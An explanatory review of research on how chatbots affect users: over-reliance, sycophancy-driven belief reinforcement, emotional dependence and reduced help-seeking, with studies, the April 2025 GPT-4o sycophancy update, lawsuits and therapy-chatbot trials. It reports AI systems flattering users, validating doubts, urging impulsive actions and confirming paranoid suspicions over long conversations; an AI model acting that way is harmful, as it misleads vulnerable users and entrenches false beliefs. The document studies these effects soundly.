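# Behavioural side effects of conversational AI: over-reliance, belief reinforcement, emotional dependence and reduced help-seeking

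## What the claimed side effects are and how they are studied

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are computer programs that converse with people in ordinary language. People use them to look up facts, draft letters and write software, and also to talk through a quarrel, a symptom or a bad week. A behavioural side effect is an unintended change in how users judge, feel or act. Four claimed side effects recur in the research: over-reliance, belief reinforcement, emotional dependence and reduced help-seeking.

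Over-reliance means following an AI's output when it is wrong and the person could have done better by checking or deciding alone. For example, a traveller might believe a chatbot's mistaken claim that a trip requires no visa and never check the embassy's website. Belief reinforcement means becoming more confident in a view one already holds, or holding a more extreme version of it, without good new evidence. Someone who half suspects that a colleague dislikes them might show a chatbot a few emails, get a sympathetic reading and become certain. One suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user without good grounds. Training on people's ratings of answers can encourage it. Another suspected cause is personalisation, in which a model adapts its answers to a user through stored memories, a profile or earlier conversations.

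The other two claims are about emotional dependence and reduced help-seeking. Emotion regulation is whatever people do, alone or with others, to change which emotions they feel and how strongly. A nurse who used to phone a sister after a hard shift and now opens a chatbot has changed how they regulate emotion, for better or worse. Emotional dependence is narrower. It means that a person keeps wanting the chatbot's company or comfort, and is distressed at losing it, whether or not it does them any good. Help-seeking means turning to friends, family or professionals with a problem, and it is appropriate when the problem calls for what they can give. A student has reduced their help-seeking if they describe months of low mood to a chatbot every night and for that reason never book an appointment with a doctor. Researchers call this displacement, meaning that chatbot use replaces contact or help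 that would otherwise have happened.

Unlike manipulation, these effects are unintended. In manipulation, somebody tries to change what a person believes or does by bypassing their judgement, as when a shop instructs its chatbot to invent a deadline so that customers buy today. When a chatbot praises a weak business plan because its developers trained it on answers people liked, the developers did not want that effect. Over-reliance is usually unintentional on the user's part too; *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists "typically unintentional" among the points on which definitions of over-reliance converge. The distinction from manipulation is less clear when a company learns that a feature keeps lonely users talking and leaves it in for that reason. Outsiders can rarely establish intent, and the effect on the user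 may be the same either way, so most of the research measures the effect and not the motive.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. When a user sends a message, the software assembles one long text containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message. If the product has a memory, the software also adds notes or passages from earlier conversations. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, trace hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements,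 to this mechanism. False sentences can therefore sound as confident as true ones.

The user's account is a large part of the model's input. Someone who writes that their manager is a bully and asks whether to resign has given one side of a dispute, and the model has no access to the other. If memory is switched on, the note "user's manager is a bully" may also be in the input when the user asks about a pay rise a month later.

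### ELIZA and the autopilot

Concern about attachment to chatbots dates back to the first chatbots. Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for a keyword and rearranged the sentence by a fixed rule, so that "I am" plus any words became "How long have you been" plus the same words. Weizenbaum gave it the part of a psychiatrist because, as *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) recounts, a psychiatrist can seem ignorant of something without spoiling the illusion of understanding. He later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He concluded that short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called the habit of reading understanding into a program's output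 the Eliza effect. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum wanted to study how people mistake such programs for intelligent ones, but a copy by another programmer, Bernie Cosell, spread over the early internet and led AI researchers to make the same mistake. The story about the secretary is weak evidence. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, accept that she used ELIZA, but they found several differently edited versions of the program's well-known sample conversation and wondered whether its unnamed "young lady" was a composite. If the anecdote is even roughly right, though, a program with very little ability can draw a person in.

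The evidence on over-reliance is firmer, and much of it comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots for errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking and thinking. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors when they obey the aid even though it is wrong and other information contradicts it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Students with a monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 for students without one. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. Professionals can make such errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000)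 describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. In medicine, Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When a supposed AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than those of a product in clinical use, so the results show that radiologists are susceptible but are weak evidence about daily practice. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

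### Measuring reliance

The students in Skitka's study made new kinds of mistakes with the aid but still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it. A single score doesn't show both effects, so researchers sort decisions by whether the AI was right and what the person did.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
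| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance here is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and people can act on advice from a system they do not much trust.

A finding that users follow a chatbot 80% of the time does not show how much they over-rely on it. Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, each ask a chatbot 100 questions, and it answers 80 correctly. Anna follows all 80 right answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones. Ben follows 60 of the right answers, rejects the other 20, and follows all 20 wrong ones. Both follow the chatbot 80% of the time, but Anna makes no errors of reliance, while Ben over-relies 20 times and under-relies 20 times.

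Suppose Ben would have given the same wrong answer unaided on ten of his 20 errors. The chatbot didn't change his answer in those cases, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision already matched the advice. Many experimenters therefore collect an answer, show the advice, and then let the person revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this two-step procedure. It allows two more precise measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer after starting out wrong when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps the right answer when the AI is wrong. Ben was right at first on the other ten of the chatbot's 20 errors and switched to its wrong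 answer every time, so his relative self-reliance is zero.

Researchers disagree about whether people who were wrong both before and after seeing wrong advice should count as over-relying. About half the studies in the review count them, and the other half leave them out. Leaving them out isolates the influence of the advice, but it also excludes people who could have caught the error by checking but did not, and they matter for chatbots. The two-step procedure, in which people answer before seeing the advice, also differs from home use, where people seldom write down their own answer first. Writing it down may make them readier to defend it.

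The table does not work for questions with no single correct answer, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes are common in personal and moral advice. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by outcomes, so that a person over-relies if they use the model and do not get the result they wanted. That works tolerably for a failed piece of code, but it would also count someone as over-relying if they took sound career advice and then lost the job in a recession through bad luck.

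### Four kinds of evidence

The single-session experiment is the cheapest design. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. They randomised which questions it got wrong and whether its style was warm or neutral, and a browser extension recorded which other sites people opened. Because the researchers controlled the errors, they could measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a quiz, an article summary and a trip-planning task, and logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 participants. Some of those who over-relied most hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but still accepted the false answer. Such experiments can show that a feature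 changes behaviour within the hour, but not whether habits form, and the stakes are usually low. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI.

A randomised trial lasting weeks goes further. It assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. If one group uses a chatbot daily for a month and another does not, researchers can detect effects on loneliness, skill or contact with friends that build slowly. The comparison group is especially useful for studying displacement, because it gives the best available estimate of what people would have done without the chatbot. The practical difficulties are considerable. Participants drop out, people in the comparison group use chatbots anyway, and few trials run long enough to follow a friendship as it lapses. Sánchez observes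 that researchers usually size medical AI trials to detect benefit and rarely to detect harm.

Researchers can also survey the same people several times without changing their habits. These surveys can cover months or years of ordinary use and show which change came first. They cannot rule out that something else, such as a divorce, caused both loneliness and chatbot use, or that people who were already struggling chose chatbots (a selection effect). They also depend on people describing their own behaviour accurately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. Self-reports therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

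Logs of real conversations, unlike experiments, record genuine problems in users' own words, and there are enough of them to include rare cases. Researchers can use them to count how often people ask for comfort or a model endorses a doubtful claim, and to trace how an exchange develops over many turns. But the logs end when the user closes the window, so unless researchers follow up, they can't tell whether the person then phoned a friend, or would have done so without the chatbot.

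### Reading the numbers

Two statistics appear throughout this research. The first, the effect size *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If scores on a loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10 points and chatbot users average 2 points more than non-users, *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.2 the groups overlap almost entirely. A randomly chosen user would be lonelier than a randomly chosen non-user about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

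Comparing group averages can also miss a harm concentrated in a few users. If a chatbot made one user in twenty worse by 0.8 standard deviations and didn't affect the rest, the group average would move by only 0.04 standard deviations. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.3 standard deviations or larger.

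Studies use odds ratios to compare groups on yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 means no difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one. The odds are 0.67 without an explanation and 0.61 with one, which gives a ratio of 0.91. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.69 to 1.20. Because that range includes 1, the experiment does not establish whether explanations made people slightly worse at catching errors, slightly better, or neither.

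Odds ratios are easy to misread as percentages. Sánchez reports a Polish study of colonoscopies done without AI. The share that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before AI tools came into routine use to 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about 21%. The odds ratio, adjusted for other factors, was 0.69, which could be misread as a 31% drop.

### Three views

One view is that chatbots change behaviour for the worse. Because they are agreeable and always available, people check information less, doubt themselves less and need one another less. A second view is that chatbots mostly help, especially people who lack other support and would realistically have nobody else to turn to in the middle of the night. A third view is that harm has not been shown, because the evidence consists largely of short experiments, correlations and striking individual cases. Ibrahim and colleagues, who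 want action now, concede that empirical evidence is generally lacking, but attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure over-reliance.

Several factual questions divide these views:

- Do people follow a chatbot when it is wrong, and does its help weaken their later effort and skill?
- Does its agreement strengthen what they already believe, and does personalisation make it agree more?
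- Does comfort from a chatbot turn into dependence?
- Do people turn to it instead of to friends, family and professionals, or in addition to them?
- Where an effect is real, can design or regulation reduce it without removing the benefit?

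## The case that chatbots change behaviour for the worse

People who hold this view mostly blame how developers train chatbots. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Myra Cheng, a computer scientist there, says she fears that "people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations". Her colleague Dan Jurafsky says in the same article that users know models flatter them but don't notice that "sycophancy is making them more self-centered, more morally dogmatic", and he calls sycophancy a safety issue that needs regulation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who's in Charge?* that developers who tune systems to short-term satisfaction may be pushing them towards "behaviors that undermine long-term empowerment". They also cite Kirk and colleagues, who argue that developers should consider the psychological ecosystem that a user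 and an assistant create together.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Developers train chatbots partly on people's approval of single answers or short conversations.
2. People tend to approve of answers that validate them, so training makes models more validating.
3. Users return to chatbots that validate them.
4. The costs, such as a lost friendship or a false belief, appear later, when nobody is rating the conversation, so they never reach the training signal.

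In this account, the outcome can occur without anyone wanting it. The least tested of the four claims is that users return. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to go back to a sycophantic model, but this finding is about stated intentions rather than behaviour.

### How approval becomes agreement

A newly pre-trained language model can continue any text but has no particular manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how its developers then train the model, first on examples of ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, helpfulness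 and whether users like the answer.

Training can involve millions of answers, too many for people to rate, so developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second program, the preference model, to predict the choice. The preference model gives each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person picks the first is usually calculated as 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

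A small bias in raters' choices can grow large at this point. Suppose raters compare two equally well-written answers to a user describing a quarrel, and 60% of the time they pick the one that takes the user's side. The preference model will learn to score that answer about 0.41 higher, which is the gap that corresponds to a 60% preference. Reinforcement learning then moves the model towards higher scores, usually with a penalty, weighted by a setting called β, for drifting away from the starting model. If training runs to its ideal end point, the odds that the model takes the user's side are the starting odds multiplied by e^(0.41/β). A model that began by taking the user's side 50% of the time would end at 60% with β at 1, and at about 98% with β at 0.1. These numbers are invented and real training mixes in other signals, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters can become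 a near-universal habit in the model, and that the size of the effect depends on the developer's settings.

Raters have an understandable reason to lean towards agreement. They can tell immediately whether an answer is kind and clear, but they often can't tell whether the advice is good. Whether advice about a sister was good, for example, depends on how she reacts, which happens after the rating is submitted. Sharma and colleagues likewise argue that most preference data record short-term preferences, so training on them may not serve users' long-term interests.

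The researchers also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded answers that confirm a dubious claim or make a personal decision for the user. They had Claude Opus 4.5 draft 3,600 conversations meant to tempt a chatbot into giving such answers, and kept the 360 most likely to succeed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger batches. If it rewarded answers of this kind, their share among its picks should have risen with batch size, but the share changed little.

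That result counts against the view that preference training must make models worse. It still offers little reassurance, because the preference model did little to remove the bad answers. The test also began with a finished model, so it cannot show how much earlier rounds of training had already contributed, and the researchers describe their automated grader as noisy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

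The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. By the company's own account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and the next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Roughly 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

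The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

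OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the new model's sycophancy. The model did well on the standard tests, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Managers released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote a week later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

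Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This admission matters most for the argument because the developer concedes that user approval pushed its model towards validating people and that its measurements did not pick up the harm.

The case has limits as evidence. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. It also published nothing on what happened to the people who used the model during those days. The flattery was crude enough that staff noticed it within three days, partly from user feedback, but a milder version that pleased people without embarrassing them might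 have stayed in the model.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues went looking for the costs in ordinary use. Two of the four, Sharma and McCain, work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the team analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. No researcher read the raw text. One model screened out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion:

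- Reality distortion means that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that an ex-partner is stalking them on the strength of a few coincidences.
- Value judgement distortion means that the user hands over questions of right and wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person".
- Action distortion means that the user hands over decisions or acts that ought to express their own values, such as the wording of a break-up message.

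The ratings measure potential, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could do this to someone. Anthropic's summary gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

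The mild column contains little that most people would call harm. A conversation is rated mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic, or if the user asks whether to send a message now. A severe rating for reality distortion requires Claude to confirm a delusional belief or fabricate information. The rates also depend heavily on the subject, with moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software development.

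The most common cause of reality distortion was sycophantic validation, in which Claude endorsed a belief the user brought. Invented facts were a rare cause. In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude responded to glitches and coincidences with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the suspicions grew more elaborate. Most conversations with reality distortion escalated in this way. Conversations about value judgements more often stayed at the same intensity, with users returning for another verdict on the same partner or boss.

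Users' ratings of such conversations are directly relevant to the argument about training. The ratings come from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which the user had pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This fits the claim that people approve of being validated but doesn't prove it, because people who press the buttons are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more challenging reply.

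The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had become real. About 720 of the 1.5 million conversations in the December sample (0.048%) contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief. Some users appeared to have acted on it by cancelling subscriptions, ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them continued to hold the belief. Another 270 or so conversations (0.018%) contained signs of action distortion. Typically, a user had sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to express regret. "It wasn't me," some wrote, and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Anthropic describes these findings as reasonable evidence rather than confirmation, since it had only the users' side of events.

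Users who had adopted false beliefs in these conversations still gave more thumbs up than average, while ratings were below average where there were signs of a distorted action. Some harms therefore do reach the training signal, when users notice them and come back to report them. False beliefs are the hardest harm to detect this way, because people who recognise a belief as false no longer hold it.

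In the December sample, the researchers found no cases in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because their method could only detect a case if the user noticed the change and told Claude in the same conversation. Someone whose sense of right and wrong has shifted will usually experience the new view as their own. The sample of rated conversations did include some with signs of distorted value judgements, and users rated those below average too.

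The severe rates may be too high or too low. More than 95% of the automated ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Moderate reality distortion was over five times as common as severe, so even occasional confusion between the two levels would change the severe rate noticeably. The researchers also saw only single conversations, not people's lives, and they think their counts of actual distortion are probably a lower bound. The findings come from one company's product, and other models attract different users and answer differently.

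Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, even though Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. The researchers could not explain the rise. New models may have contributed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the mix of users who rate conversations may have changed. Anthropic stresses that users were seldom passive. They asked "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and Claude obliged. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not enough.

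### Severe cases and the courts

The best-known cases behind this view are much more serious than sending a text message and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 viewpoint article in *JMIR Mental Health* on delusional experiences that emerged from conversations with chatbots. Clinical accounts like these can establish the order of events in one person's life, such as whether the delusion or the heavy use came first, but not what would have happened without the chatbot.

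Most of the public detail comes from allegations in lawsuits. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits at the same time. Because settlements avoid a trial, they leave unresolved whether the chatbots caused the harm.

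OpenAI faces many more claims. In August 2025 the Raine family sued it for wrongful death, product liability and negligence after their teenage son's suicide (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old; four of the seven had died by suicide. Those plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), their lawyers say that the survivors developed delusional disorders that led to involuntary commitment, debt and damaged careers.

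In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve such cases in San Francisco, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules on defective products. The families reply that favouring emotional intimacy over safety was a design choice and therefore a defect.

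A federal suit alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss it. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge was ruling on OpenAI's objection that relatives had filed two overlapping suits in different courts, so the decision doesn't establish what the chatbot did.

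State governments have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states also present sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. If they could prove that, the harm would no longer be a side effect. OpenAI describes the April update as a mistake, and it is hard to tell which account is right without internal documents, which the lawsuits may make public.

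Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common any of this is, because lawyers choose the worst cases and the complaints give one side. For frequency, the main source is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October. The company estimated that in a given week:

- 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania
- 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent
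- 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.07% of them is 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figure City AM's *ChatGPT* reported. The same method gives 1.2 million for each of the other two groups. Some users are in more than one group, so the three numbers can't simply be added.

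These figures are also less certain than they look. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will raise false alarms. If only one user in 10,000 had such symptoms, and the system caught all of them but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, it would report 0.07%, and six out of every seven flags would be false. The real error rate could be higher or lower.

A more basic objection is that a rate without a baseline does not show causation. Mental illness was common before chatbots, as OpenAI points out, and any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal in a given week. To show that ChatGPT made people ill, researchers would need to know how many of these users would have had the same symptoms without it. The 560,000 could include people whose delusions the chatbot caused, people who were already unwell and confided in it, and people it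 encouraged to see a doctor. The objection is correct and also applies to the Claude figures, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero, because a total that looks unremarkable could still include a real increase.

Those who think chatbots do harm can answer that their case doesn't depend on chatbots causing the illness. If half a million people a week are already in that condition when they turn to a chatbot, the replies they get matter a great deal. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 mental health conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. By its automated grading, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of them, and the October version in 92%. Ordinary conversations are easier, so neither figure describes typical use, but the gap suggests that the reply a person in crisis gets depends heavily on the developer's choices. Only a comparison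 with similar people who got different replies, or none, could establish how many people ended up worse off because of a bad reply.

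## The case that chatbots mostly help people who lack other support

People who think chatbots mostly help compare using one with what a distressed person would otherwise have done, which is often likely to be nothing. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help. In high-income countries, only 23% of people with depression get even minimally adequate treatment, and waits for mental health services average more than three months. Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

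Friends are not always available either. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* describes people who opened a chatbot during a panic attack at two in the morning. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) found in Reddit discussions that others turn to chatbots because they do not want to burden anyone. Fear of judgement also keeps people silent, though that fear is often exaggerated. In a survey of American students cited in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 7% said they would judge a peer for seeking help, but 41% believed others would judge them.

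This fear may matter more than cost or opening hours. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline in the United States is free, open all night and reachable by text. Yet *AI Is Changing How People Seek Mental Health Support* (Ueda-Ballmer, 2026) describes a study in which young adults were far more likely to name AI than 988 as a possible source of support.

In its strongest form, the argument is only that many users would otherwise have had no help and that the chatbot leaves those users better off. This can be true even if chatbots are not as good as a therapist or a friend. For someone lying awake alone, a chatbot that flatters its user may be worse than a frank friend but still better than no company.

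### Talking to a human as a barrier

Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier*, looked at whether people who fear judgement find a chatbot more helpful. They surveyed users of Ash, a chatbot designed for emotional support, and analysed the 395 who had written about their experience of therapy or their reasons for avoiding it. Two coders recorded which of them mentioned shame or stigma (19%), trouble getting access to a suitable therapist (17%) or cost (24%). Users also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they believed Ash could help with their mental health.

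People who mentioned shame or stigma rated Ash 0.45 points higher than those who did not (*d* = 0.42), after adjusting for age, gender and comfort in discussing mental health. The gap was 0.31 points for access problems (*d* = 0.29). Mentioning cost was not clearly linked to ratings, but people who mentioned it had 70% more sessions with Ash, which was free at the time.

In the written answers, one person said, "I'm embarrassed. Guys should have it together." Another was "terrified of the idea of opening up to someone real" who did it for profit, and a third said that local specialists were "booked months ahead". Of the 42 people who criticised Ash, 17 missed a human presence and eight said it did not challenge them. One of those eight had used Ash for the same issue as their husband, and concluded that AI "always sides with the person using the app".

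The link with shame fits the argument badly because it appeared only among people who had already seen a professional. In that group, those who mentioned shame gave Ash an average of 4.46, and the rest gave it 3.82. Among people who had never seen a professional, both averages were 3.96. If stigma made chatbots valuable to people whom it keeps out of therapy, the link should have appeared among them too. The wording of the survey may partly explain the result. The researchers asked people who had never been to therapy why they hadn't gone, but asked the others for any further thoughts about the professionals they had seen. Those who mentioned judgement in answer to the second question may have been describing a bad therapist. The groups that mentioned shame were also small, with 46 and 25 people.

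A survey of people who chose Ash cannot show that it improved their health. People who tried Ash and disliked it are also less likely to be on its mailing list or to answer the survey. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes Ash.

### The Flourish trial

Cachia and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app, with 486 undergraduates at three American institutions in autumn 2024. The researchers asked one group to use the app at least two days a week and put the other on a waiting list. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o models. It talked with users about their mood and then suggested an activity, such as walking in nature or complimenting somebody. Students filled in questionnaires at the start and at weeks two, four and six.

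By week six the app group reported more positive emotion than the waiting-list control group (*d* = 0.33, up from 0.23 at week four). Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster in the app group. Belonging and resilience also improved relative to the control group. Mindfulness and flourishing, a broad measure that covers meaning and relationships, held steady in the app group but declined in the control group. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress. Most of the students were not ill, so their scores on the clinical measures had limited room to improve.

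These results are modest. The six favourable outcomes had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, where a p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the app did nothing. The team tested 12 main outcomes, and none of the six would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. But chance alone would produce, on average, fewer than one such result in 12 tests, so it is unlikely to explain all six, even though measures such as loneliness and belonging overlap.

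Expectation is harder to rule out because the students knew whether they had the app, rated themselves, and had nothing to compare it with. Some of the benefit could therefore come from feeling looked after, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. Cachia and Zhao work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The authors who recruited students and collected the data declare no such ties. The team also registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data and code, which makes mistakes easier to catch.

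The trial also provides only indirect evidence about people who lack support. The researchers recruited ordinary students and found no sign that the benefit depended on students' initial mental health. They suspect that loneliness fell partly because Flourish prompts users to do things with other people, which a general assistant may not do.

### Therapy chatbots and general assistants

The participants in a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth, were closer to the people this argument is about. CTBH's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that the researchers recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Almost three-quarters of the Therabot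 group were receiving no medication or other therapy.

After eight weeks, average symptoms in the Therabot group had fallen by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19%. Those percentages overstate the chatbot's effect, because people often join a trial when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. The comparison with the waiting-list group is better evidence, and *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that the Therabot group improved more on all three conditions. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, and use sometimes rose in the middle of the night.

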